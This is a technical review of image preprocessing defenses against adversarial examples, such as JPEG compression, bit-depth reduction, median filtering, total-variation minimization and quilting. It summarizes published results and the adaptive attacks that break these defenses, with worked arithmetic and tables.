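Nearly every step of JPEG is easy to backpropagate through, because the color conversion, the averaging of color values, the DCT, the division by the quantization table and their inverses use only multiplication and addition. Rounding is the exception. Its output is constant between jumps, so an attacker who backpropagates through it gets a gradient of zero.

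Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), replaced the staircase with

r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

This function is never more than 0.125 away from true rounding. For example, it gives 2.001 at x = 2.1 and 2.064 at x = 2.4. Its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero at whole numbers and grows to 0.75 halfway between them. The gradient is therefore weighted toward coefficients close to a rounding boundary, which the attacker can push to a different multiple with the smallest change.

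An attacker who replaces rounding with r can run FGSM or its iterative form on the approximate JPEG and the classifier together. The attacker uses the approximation only to compute the perturbation. Shin and Song tested the resulting images on a system with a real JPEG encoder and the ResNet-50 classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet images.

They soon found that an attack on one quality setting often failed at others, so they also attacked four systems at once, with qualities 25, 50 and 75 and with no JPEG at all. If Lᵢ is the loss of system i, the combined gradient is

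Σᵢ (1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)) · ∇Lᵢ

The attack gives each gradient a larger weight when its loss is still small, so it concentrates on the systems it has not yet fooled. Losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 give weights of about 0.98, 0.96, 0.89 and 0.18.

The next table gives accuracy under untargeted iterative FGSM with a budget of 1/255. Rows show the system whose gradient the attacker used, and columns show the system that classified the resulting images.

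| Gradient from | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier alone (static) | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| All four systems | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

The static attack greatly overstates how well JPEG at quality 25 works as a defense. Accuracy is 52.0 percent under that attack but 12.9 percent under one that includes the compression. An undefended classifier gets 1.6 percent, so JPEG makes the attacker's task somewhat harder at this tiny budget, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 10.5 points, to 60.2 percent. The benefit shrinks quickly as the budget grows. At 3/255, an attack that included compression at quality 50 left the system it targeted with 0.6 percent accuracy.

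The contrast was sharper for targeted attacks. Here the percentages are the attacker's success rates, with a budget of 7/255.

| Gradient from | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (static) | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four systems | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Against JPEG compression at quality 25, the static attack succeeded 0.1 percent of the time and the combined attack 69.1 percent. The combined attack's images also fooled the undefended classifier 97.2 percent of the time. An attacker who prepared for all four systems would therefore not need to know which one was in use.

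### Why an attack on one quality fails at another

Attacks that work at one JPEG quality setting can fail at another. In the untargeted test, images that defeated JPEG at quality 25 lowered accuracy only from 70.7 to 62.2 percent when JPEG wasn't applied. Shin and Song describe such images as overly specialized to one quality. They don't analyze the cause, but it may be JPEG's rounding step.

For example, a brightness coefficient with a table entry of 40 has a step of 80 at quality 25 and 20 at quality 75. If the clean value is 35 and an attacker raises it to 41, then at quality 25 the clean value rounds to 0 and the perturbed value to 80, so JPEG magnifies the change from 6 to 80. At quality 75, both values round to 40 and the change disappears. Without JPEG, the classifier receives the original change of 6.

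An attack on quality 75 fails at quality 25 for a similar reason. If the attacker lowers the same coefficient from 35 to 29, quality 75 rounds the two values to 40 and 20, while quality 25 rounds both to 0. The attacker at quality 75 can also use higher-frequency waves that quality 25 erases. In Shin and Song's targeted test at 9/255, images made for quality 75 succeeded 94.6 percent of the time at that setting, 6.0 percent at quality 50 and 0.7 percent at quality 25.

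This dependence gives a defender some reason to keep the quality secret or to change it, as Das and colleagues proposed. The combined attack shows that this protection is limited, because a single perturbation can work at several settings. But Shin and Song tested it only on the four systems included in the attack, so their results don't show how well it would work at other settings, such as quality 35.

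### Closer copies of JPEG

*Differentiable JPEG*, by Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), reviews the earlier approximations and identifies details they left out, such as the limit of 255 on table entries. At quality 1, the scale is 5,000 percent, so the first brightness entry would be 800, but a real encoder uses 255. Shin and Song's version lacks the limit and so compresses far more heavily than real JPEG. For one sample image at quality 1, its output had a structural similarity of 0.616 to a real encoder's output, on a scale where 1 means identical. Reich and colleagues' version reached 0.978. At quality 50, the two versions were almost equally close to the real encoder's output.

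For an attacker, it matters more that a differentiable version of JPEG gives useful gradients than that it copies JPEG closely. In his thesis, which covers the same work, Reich attacked a ResNet-50 behind a real JPEG encoder on 5,000 ImageNet images, using iterative FGSM with a budget of 3 levels. Averaged over qualities 1 to 99, accuracy was 66.8 percent without an attack, 15.1 percent under an attack using Shin and Song's version and 14.4 percent under one using the new version. The gap between the two attacks was widest at the lowest qualities, which few defenders would want to use, since the classifier got only 33.4 percent of images right at qualities 1 to 10 even without an attack.

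The choice of substitute for rounding made a much larger difference when Reich varied it and kept the rest of the new version fixed.

| Substitute for rounding | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Cubic (Shin and Song's) | 14.4% |
| Sigmoid | 20.3% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 22.5% |
| Straight lines with a slope of 0.1 | 25.7% |
| Fourier series with ten terms | 39.5% |

The Fourier series approximates the staircase with a sum of sine waves. It follows the steps fairly closely, but it ripples, so its slope often points in the wrong direction. When the attack uses this approximation, JPEG appears to have 39.5 percent robust accuracy, but an attack using a different formula reduces that to 14.4 percent. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because its approximation is poor, not because the defense is strong.

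*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) also found the cubic function closer to real JPEG than the Fourier series at every quality setting in tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reused the cubic function to attack defenses that combine JPEG with other operations. But the best choice may depend on the task, since *TAFIM* (2021), which adds perturbations to photographs of faces to disrupt image-manipulation software, got its best results with x − sin(2πx)/2π.

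Another option is the straight-through estimator, which uses true rounding in the forward pass but treats its slope as 1 in the backward pass. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies it to perturbations meant to protect personal photographs from use in training deepfake generators. These perturbations must survive compression to work. Some attacks on JPEG defenses go further and treat the entire compression step as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient.

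The gap between static and adaptive results persists with newer classifiers. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, tested JPEG at quality 25 on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, against ten steps of iterative FGSM with a budget of 8/255. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

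| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, with JPEG | 100% | 100% |
| Attack, no JPEG | 4% | 1% |
| Static attack, with JPEG | 98% | 56% |
| Adaptive attack, with JPEG | 21% | 4% |

Räber and colleagues call the static attack "black-box", although it uses the classifier's own gradients. Even against this attack, JPEG was a mediocre defense for the transformer. They varied the JPEG quality from 5 to 95, and no setting withstood the adaptive attack. For ResNet-50, the best settings, 15 and 25, kept accuracy at about 20 percent. The defense in these experiments was a differentiable approximation of JPEG, so the attacker had its exact gradient, which no attacker has against a real encoder. However, the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might have lowered accuracy further.

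All these experiments assume that the defender compresses the image after the attacker has changed it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) instead perturbed images that were already compressed, and found that classifiers were often easier to fool than on uncompressed images (*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*).

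## Bit-depth reduction and median filtering, 2017

Xu and colleagues' defense, feature squeezing, uses even simpler operations than JPEG compression. A pixel with three 8-bit color values can be any of about 16.8 million colors, far more than a person or a classifier needs to recognize a picture, and an attacker can use the surplus to hide changes. A "squeezer" maps many slightly different images to the same one. The squeezers they tested either round the pixel values (bit-depth reduction) or smooth the image.

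### Rounding pixel values

With i bits, a pixel value has 2^i allowed levels. For a value x on a scale of 0 to 1, the squeezer computes

g(x) = round(x · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

Reducing pixel values to 1 bit leaves only black and white, with the cutoff at 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Four bits leave 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. Three bits, which Guo and colleagues tried on ImageNet, leave 8 levels about 36 apart.

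Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value by 2 and the defender rounds to 4 bits, which leaves only multiples of 17. A value of 3 becomes 5, and both round to 0, so rounding removes the change. A value of 7 becomes 9, which rounds to 17 instead of 0, so the change grows from 2 to 17. Of the whole numbers from 0 to 16, only 7 and 8 cross the midpoint when raised by 2. If pixel values are evenly distributed, rounding removes the change in about 88 percent of pixels and enlarges it to 17 in the other 12 percent.

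The average change is then 17 × 2/17 = 2, the same as before rounding, just as with evenly spread JPEG coefficients. The average matters because most attacks coordinate small changes across many pixels. For example, an attacker might move each of the 150,000 pixel values in an ImageNet photograph by 2 in the direction that harms a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude. Rounding leaves the average shift in the classifier's score unchanged, and the random variation around that average is less than 1 percent of the shift. Rounding also makes the perturbation almost three times as large in the L2 norm.

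As with JPEG, rounding works better when the clean values are already close to the allowed levels. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) analyzes the extreme case, in which an attacker adds an update to an image that lies exactly on the levels, then rounds again. According to the paper, rounding is likely to erase a small update completely, while a large one keeps nearly its full size. MNIST digits rounded to 1 bit come close to this case because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. A change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8.

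Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier's first layer to 3 bits and compared the outputs for clean and adversarial images. When the attacker had changed the pixels by one or two levels, rounding brought the two sets closer together. Above 3 levels, it pushed them further apart. If the outputs had been evenly distributed, rounding would have pushed them apart for the small perturbations too, so many of them were probably well away from a rounding boundary.

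### Median and non-local filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. Here is a 3×3 patch of a smooth gray surface in which an attacker has turned the central pixel white:

| 120 | 122 | 121 |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | 255 | 123 |
| 118 | 121 | 120 |

In order, the values are 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 121, 122, 123 and 255. The fifth is 121, so the filter restores the gray. An average over the same window would give 135 and leave a visible smudge. The attacker would have to change at least five of the nine pixels to push the median outside the range of the clean values.

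Median filtering suits a defense against L0 attacks, which change few pixels but change them a lot. One such attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), repeatedly alters the pixels with the most influence on the target class. The L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack instead runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixels that contribute least, and repeats until the attack fails on the remaining pixels. On CIFAR-10, its examples differed from the originals in about 2 percent of pixels, but by as much as 70 percent of the full brightness range. Rounding cannot remove a change that large. The median filter, however, cannot remove a small change applied equally to every pixel in a window, because adding 4 to all nine pixels also adds 4 to their median.

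Xu and colleagues mostly used a 2×2 window, which has no single middle value. Their software took the larger of the two middle values, so it replaced each pixel with the second-brightest of the four in the window. This can filter out two blackened pixels in a window but only one whitened pixel.

Their other smoothing method, non-local means, takes each small patch of the image and searches a wider area for similar patches. It then replaces the center of the patch with a weighted average, giving more weight to closer matches. If the noise averages out to zero, it cancels while the edges stay sharp. The results below use 3×3 patches, an 11×11 search window and a filter strength of 4.

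### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and attacked the undefended classifiers. They adjusted the attacks to produce high-confidence examples where they could, rounded the results to 8-bit pixel values, and then applied the squeezers. The targeted attacks aimed for either the next class in the list or the class with the lowest predicted probability, and the table gives the range over both targets.

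| Accuracy | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | Carlini–Wagner L2 | Carlini–Wagner L0 | All attacks | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no squeezer | 1% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3–10% | 0% | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, 4-bit | 5% | 4% | 44% | 66–79% | 82–84% | 38–67% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 22% | 28% | 72% | 75–81% | 81–84% | 85% | 68.1% | 65.4% |
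| ImageNet, non-local means | 10% | 25% | 57% | 77–82% | 86–87% | 43–47% | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, no squeezer | 15% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 21% | 29% | 72% | 69–74% | 84% | 7–10% | 44.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 38% | 56% | 83% | 84–86% | 83–87% | 85–88% | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 27% | 46% | 76% | 80–84% | 84–88% | 11% | 53.0% | 91.2% |

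The CIFAR-10 averages also include JSMA, against which the median filter reached 76 to 84 percent.

With the median filter, accuracy on ImageNet was 68.1 percent on adversarial images and 65.4 percent on clean ones. The two figures aren't comparable, because Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labeled correctly, whereas the clean figure also counts images that it gets wrong even without a filter. The 68.1 percent also depends on the choice of attacks. Six of the nine were versions of Carlini–Wagner, and the average over FGSM and its iterative form alone would be 25 percent.

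The median filter also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points, which more than doubled the classifier's errors. Rounding to 4 bits lowered it by only 1.7 points but did little against the L0 attacks, as expected from the arithmetic.

Rounding worked best on MNIST. Reducing images to one bit per pixel lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43 to 99.33 percent, and accuracy was 92 percent against FGSM and 87 percent against iterative FGSM, even though both attacks could change each pixel by 0.3. Rounding to one bit corrected none of the Carlini–Wagner L0 examples, while a 3×3 median filter corrected 59 to 67 percent of them.

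### Why some attacks were easier to undo

FGSM and its iterative form are older and cruder than the Carlini–Wagner attacks, yet their images were much harder to repair. Xu and colleagues called this surprising and suspected that the older attacks made larger perturbations. Xu, Evans and Qi had given a related explanation earlier that year in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a short note on the 2×2 median filter. They wrote that the Carlini–Wagner attacks were easy to undo partly because they changed images so little. In their test on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the filter raised accuracy under untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks from 0 to between 66 and 71 percent. Accuracy on clean images with the same filter was only 73 percent.

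These results may mean that squeezing mostly undid attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance restores the correct label. The next table allows a rough check, using the main paper's measurements of some of the attacks. The largest pixel change is converted to levels out of 255, and "confidence" is the probability the undefended classifier assigned to its wrong label.

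| Attack | Largest change | L2 norm | Confidence | Accuracy after 2×2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, FGSM | 2.0 | 3.01 | 64.0% | 22% |
| ImageNet, iterative FGSM | 1.0 | 1.41 | 99.7% | 28% |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner L∞, least likely class | 2.6 | 1.91 | 81.4% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM | 2.0 | 0.37 | 95.3% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner L∞, next class | 3.1 | 0.45 | 98.2% | 84% |

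Perturbation size cannot fully explain which images the filter corrected. On both datasets, iterative FGSM made smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack in the table, in both norms, yet the filter corrected far fewer of the FGSM images. Confidence doesn't explain the pattern either. The FGSM images on ImageNet had the lowest confidence and were the hardest to repair, while the Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 had higher confidence and were easier to repair.

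The Carlini–Wagner images also lay some way past the decision boundary. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, give the margin in these experiments as κ = 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A logit lead of 10 makes the target class about 22,000 times as probable as any other.

A looser version of this reading fits better. The Carlini–Wagner optimizer shrinks the perturbation until the target class has only the required lead on the undefended classifier. Iterative FGSM keeps lowering the probability of the true class until it runs out of steps, so the true class may still be well behind after the filter removes part of the perturbation. DeepFool, which also stops as soon as it succeeds, fits the same pattern. The L0 results need a separate explanation, which is that a median filter removes isolated pixels. L0 attacks also minimize their perturbations,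 but on CIFAR-10 rounding to 4 bits corrected at most 10 percent of the Carlini–Wagner L0 images, so not every change to the image undoes a minimal perturbation.

### Squeezing as a detector

Xu and colleagues did not propose using any squeezer alone as a defense, and they gave an example of how an attacker could exploit one. If the system rounds each pixel to 1 bit, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a plain gray square, but after rounding, the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

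They proposed a detector instead. The classifier labels the original image and several squeezed versions. For each squeezed version, the system adds up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's, which gives a score from 0, for identical predictions, to 2. The system rejects the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 5 percent of clean images would be rejected. The best combinations of squeezers detected 98 percent of the successful static attacks on MNIST and about 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 21 percent of the FGSM images on CIFAR-10.

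Sharma and Chen used the detector to test the role of the margin more directly. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 images from each dataset, raising κ and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The results for untargeted attacks were as follows.

| Dataset | κ | Attacks that passed the detector | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
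| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

The attacker only had to set a larger margin and did not need to know anything about squeezing. This is good evidence that the original detection rates depended on the low margin of the attacks. Still, a static attack needed considerably more distortion to pass the detector, about five times the distortion at κ = 10 for a 96 percent success rate on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen judged the resulting images to have little visible distortion, although they found it more noticeable in targeted attacks. Iterative FGSM could pass the MNIST detector every time only with changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, which anyone would notice.

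### Attacks that take squeezing into account

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the squeezers and the detector with full knowledge of both. For each dataset, they took a random sample of 100 images and used the Carlini–Wagner L2 method on those that were correctly classified.

For the median filter, they attacked the filter and classifier together as one model. This works because the median is always the value of one pixel in the window. Its derivative is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the rest, so the attacker can use backpropagation to find which pixels' values currently pass through the filter.

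Rounding has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran the optimizer on the classifier alone. After each step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier mislabeled the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points near the original and kept the successful image with the smallest distortion. The method relies on the optimizer happening to produce images that are still mislabeled after rounding, and they warned that it might not succeed in general.

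It succeeded on every image in the main tests. The only exception among all the settings was 2-bit rounding on MNIST, at 99 percent.

| Preprocessing | Mean L2 distortion, MNIST | Mean L2 distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 1-bit | 3.86 | – |
| 3-bit | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median | 1.29 | – |
| 5×5 median | 0.61 | – |

The median filter had looked like the best squeezer against static attacks on CIFAR-10, but it gave no protection against this attack. On MNIST, the wide filter made the attacker's task easier, probably because it damages the digits. A straight stroke two pixels wide covers 10 of the 25 pixels in a 5×5 window, so the median is the background color and the stroke disappears.

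Rounding to 3 bits raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 more than fourfold, from 0.214 to 0.945. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the smaller distortion changes each value by about 1 level out of 255, and the larger by a little over 4. He and colleagues described both as imperceptible.

They also tried a search that handles rounding directly. It treats each pixel of the rounded image as a random draw from the allowed levels and adjusts their probabilities, which do have useful gradients. This search also fooled the classifier on every image, but with a mean distortion of 2.32 on CIFAR-10. Most of that distortion came from rounding, since rounding the clean images to 3 bits moves them by 2.27.

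### The combined scheme and the dispute over distortion

The detector should be harder to beat than a single squeezer, because the attacker has to fool the classifier on the original image while keeping the predictions for the original and squeezed copies close together. Warren He and colleagues attacked a version that compared the original, a rounded copy and a copy smoothed with a 2×2 median filter. Their optimizer used gradients from the original and the smoothed copy, and they used the rounded copy only to compute the detector's score.

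They again succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the mean distortion was 4.76, about 23 percent more than for 1-bit rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.601, and the detector scored the adversarial images as less suspicious on average than clean ones (0.168 against 0.225).

The CIFAR-10 figure also casts doubt on the 0.945 for 3-bit rounding alone. An image that passes the combined detector must get nearly the same probabilities after rounding, so it will usually also fool a classifier that uses only rounding. The smallest successful perturbation against rounding alone should therefore average no more than about 0.6. The random search evidently missed many smaller perturbations that would have worked, so the modest protection that rounding seemed to offer was partly due to a weak attack.

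He and colleagues concluded in their preprint that combining weak defenses does not significantly improve robustness. In the published workshop version, they wrote more cautiously that it does not "automatically" do so, and that a better combination might still exist.

Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper by running the same attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The untargeted attack now succeeded on 68 percent of images, and the targeted ones on 44 and 24 percent. Their main objection was that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. The most altered pixel in a successful image changed on average by about 0.8 to 0.9 of the full range, and many of the digits looked obviously suspicious or unrecognizable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded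 1 percent of the time and the targeted ones never did.

The objection is fair for MNIST, where a distortion of 4 or 5 is easy to see. But the 1 percent figure is probably too favorable. If Xu and colleagues clipped finished perturbations, as their description suggests, the attacker never searched for the best perturbation within the limit. They ran the test only on MNIST, because they lacked a suitable implementation of non-local means for the detectors on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed a distortion of 0.601 against their version of the detector. That comes to less than 3 levels per pixel value, which is hard to call suspicious.

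Xu and colleagues also suggested randomizing the squeezers. When they drew the cutoff for 1-bit rounding from a bell curve centered on 0.5, the untargeted attack's success rate fell from 68 to 17 percent. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised it to 46.5 percent, with even larger perturbations.

### Why rounding works on digits

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) explained why MNIST is a special case. For rounding to protect a classifier, the clean pixel values must form clusters so far apart that an attacker cannot move a pixel from one to another. The clusters must also be small enough that rounding doesn't merge colors the classifier needs to distinguish. In a typical MNIST image, an attacker can change the rounded value of only 47 of the 784 pixels.

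CIFAR-10 colors have no such gaps. Even when images are rounded to 300 colors chosen to suit the dataset, the attacker could produce as many different rounded images as by freely choosing any of the 300 colors for 276 of the 1,024 pixels and leaving the rest fixed.

To measure the consequences, Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers with rounded inputs using backward pass differentiable approximation, with a smooth curve in place of the rounding steps. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column gives results for networks they retrained on rounded images.

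| Dataset and number of levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 (no rounding) | 99.2% | 0.0% | – |
| MNIST, 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 94.4% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% | 46.4% |

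On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit clearly helps even against an attacker who knows about it. For a smaller perturbation budget of 0.1, Chen and colleagues proved that no attack could succeed on 96.4 percent of the test images. They listed every black-and-white picture that an attacker could produce from each image and checked that the classifier labeled all of them correctly.

On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding raised robust accuracy by only 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues had measured 84 percent accuracy with the same setting against static Carlini–Wagner L2 attacks, but on a different classifier. Retraining helped more, and with 8 levels it also restored clean accuracy to 92.3 percent. However, adversarial training without rounding gave 45.5 percent robust accuracy at a budget four times as large (8/255), and rounding to 16 levels raised that only to 47.1 percent.

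## Total-variation minimization and image quilting, 2017

He et al. defeated the median filter by backpropagating through it. Guo et al. thought the filter was probably a weak defense because attackers could do this, and they looked for preprocessors without this weakness. In their view, whether an attacker can include the preprocessor in the attack matters most in practice.

Guo and colleagues therefore preferred preprocessors that are both non-differentiable and random. An attacker facing a random preprocessor needs a perturbation that works on the whole range of images it might produce, which should be harder than fooling the classifier on a single processed image. They chose total-variation minimization and image quilting because each has both properties, and expected them to be stronger than rounding, JPEG compression or non-local means, which always turn the same input into the same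 output.

### Rebuilding an image from half its pixels

Guo and colleagues call their first method "total variance minimization", but it has nothing to do with statistical variance. Total variation measures how much neighboring pixels differ, and Rudin, Osher and Fatemi used it to remove noise from images in 1992. Guo and colleagues added a random step. The defender drops each color value with a probability of 0.5, then looks for an image z that fits the remaining values and has little total variation:

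minimize over z:  ½ · Σᵢ mᵢ · (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the incoming image, mᵢ is 1 if the defender kept value i and 0 if not, and the weight λ is 0.03. For a single row of pixels, TV(z) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbors. For a full image, it also includes the vertical differences. The objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

This version of the objective follows the code that Guo and colleagues released. In the paper, the first term is not squared, and the differences are multiplied by 1 − X. Because the text uses X = 1 for the values the defender keeps, the printed formula would fit the dropped values and ignore the kept ones. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defenses, reprints the same formula. The error is harmless at a drop probability of 0.5, because each value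 is then equally likely to be dropped or kept.

In a row of 16 pixels, for example, pixels 1 to 8 have the value 100 and pixels 9 to 16 have the value 140, with an edge of height 40 between them. The attacker adds 2 to every odd-numbered pixel and subtracts 2 from every even-numbered one. The defender happens to keep pixels 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 and 16, which now have the values 102, 98, 102, 98, 142, 138, 142 and 138. The weight of 0.03 applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, so on the 0-to-255 scale it becomes 0.03 × 255 = 7.65.

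| Candidate for z | Mismatch term | Total variation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the perturbed row | 0 | 100 | 765 |
| Exact at the kept pixels, no extra ripple between them | 0 | 68 | 520 |
| 100 on the left, 140 on the right | 16 | 40 | 322 |
| 101.9 on the left, 138.1 on the right | 31 | 36.2 | 307 |
| 120 everywhere | 1,616 | 0 | 1,616 |

The fourth candidate is the best possible. It has no ripple, and the edge keeps 36 of its 40 levels. The edge shrinks a little because moving the left side up by t adds 2t² to the mismatch term and cuts the total-variation term by 7.65t, so the sum is lowest at t = 1.9. The clean row with the same kept pixels gives exactly the same result, so the perturbation has disappeared.

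The method can remove less of the perturbation with other random draws or other attacks. If the defender had kept three 102s and one 98 on the left, that side would come out 1 level higher. If the attacker had added 2 to the whole left side and subtracted 2 from the whole right side, both changes would remain in full. The method also removes faint texture from clean images. In this row, it would flatten an edge lower than about 3.8 levels along with the ripple. If the defender had dropped pixel 9, any value between those of the two sides would fit that pixel equally well, so the exact position of the edge would be uncertain.

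Guo and colleagues say the reconstruction leaves out adversarial perturbations because they "tend to be small and localized". Many are small, but FGSM changes every pixel, so dropping half the pixels leaves the perturbation in the other half. In the example, smoothing removes the ripple, and dropping pixels mainly adds randomness.

The method may also be easier to differentiate than claimed. Although the solver is complicated, its output in this example is a simple function of the input. Raising any of the four kept pixels on the left by 1 raises that whole side by ¼.

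### Replacing patches with clean ones

Image quilting, which Efros and Freeman introduced in 2001 for synthesizing textures, assembles a picture from small pieces of other pictures. Guo and colleagues built a database of 1,000,000 patches, each 5×5 pixels and free of adversarial changes, from ImageNet training photographs. The defense replaces each 5×5 patch of an incoming image with one chosen at random from the K most similar patches in the database. In the released code, neighboring patches overlap by 2 pixels, and a minimum graph cut joins them along the seam where they differ least.

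The finished image contains only clean pixels, but the attacker still has some influence over it because the perturbed input determines which patches the defender selects. Quilting in effect rounds each patch of the input to one of a million allowed patches. A 5×5 color patch consists of 75 numbers, and changing each by 2 moves the patch by about 17 in the L2 norm. Suppose the nearest database patch is at a distance of 60. If the next nearest is at 100, this perturbation cannot change which one is chosen, so it has no effect on the output. If the next nearest is at 62, the defender may paste in a different patch, which could be much further than 17 from the original choice.

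Guo and colleagues compared a clean and an attacked photograph after applying each defense. Total-variation minimization removed nearly all of the perturbation in the smooth background but changed textured regions. After quilting, the remaining differences appeared smaller in the textured regions. The researchers concluded that the two defenses work in different ways, which was a reason to try combining them.

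Both methods need much more computation than rounding or blurring. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that total-variation minimization slows classification because it solves an optimization problem for every image. Quilting was too slow to run during training, so Guo and colleagues processed the training images in advance.

### Attacks on an unchanged network

Guo and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet alongside bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, JPEG compression at quality 75, and a crop-and-rescale method. In the crop-and-rescale method, the defender takes 30 random 90×90-pixel crops from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the network's predictions. Each crop covers about 16 percent of the image. Like Luo and colleagues' foveation, cropping changes the position and scale of the perturbation.

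The experiments differ in which network the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

| Experiment | Network the attacker used | Network that classified the images | Did the attack include the preprocessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing at test time only | Original ResNet-50 | Original ResNet-50 | No |
| Retraining | Original ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 retrained on processed images | No |
| Combined defenses | Original ResNet-50 | Four kinds of retrained network | No |
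| New attacks | Retrained ResNet-50 | Retrained ResNet-50 | No |

The attacks were FGSM, its iterative form, DeepFool and the untargeted Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. Guo and colleagues measured each attack's strength as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 130 levels, a strength of 0.06 is a change of about 8 levels per value.

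"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a margin of κ = 0, then multiplied the finished perturbation to make the attack stronger. For attacks on the original network at a strength of 0.06, the multiplier in the released code is 31.5. The scaled perturbation keeps the direction that was best for a very small change. A new search at the larger size would probably have found a more harmful perturbation, so these results may overstate accuracy even under attacks that ignore the preprocessor.

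The network's accuracy on clean images was 76 percent. Without preprocessing, FGSM fooled it on 80 to 90 percent of images, and the other attacks fooled it on nearly all of them. Averaging over crops gave the correct label for 40 to 60 percent of adversarial images, and total-variation minimization or quilting did so for 30 to 40 percent. With quilting, accuracy on adversarial images hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

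Cropping had an unfair advantage in this comparison because ResNet-50 had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled photographs but not on quilted or smoothed ones. Some of the errors after quilting were therefore due to the images' difference from the training data rather than to the perturbation.

### Retraining on processed images

To remove this disadvantage, Guo and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks on rounded, compressed, smoothed or quilted images. They then tested these networks on the adversarial images already made for the original ResNet-50, which makes this a black-box test.

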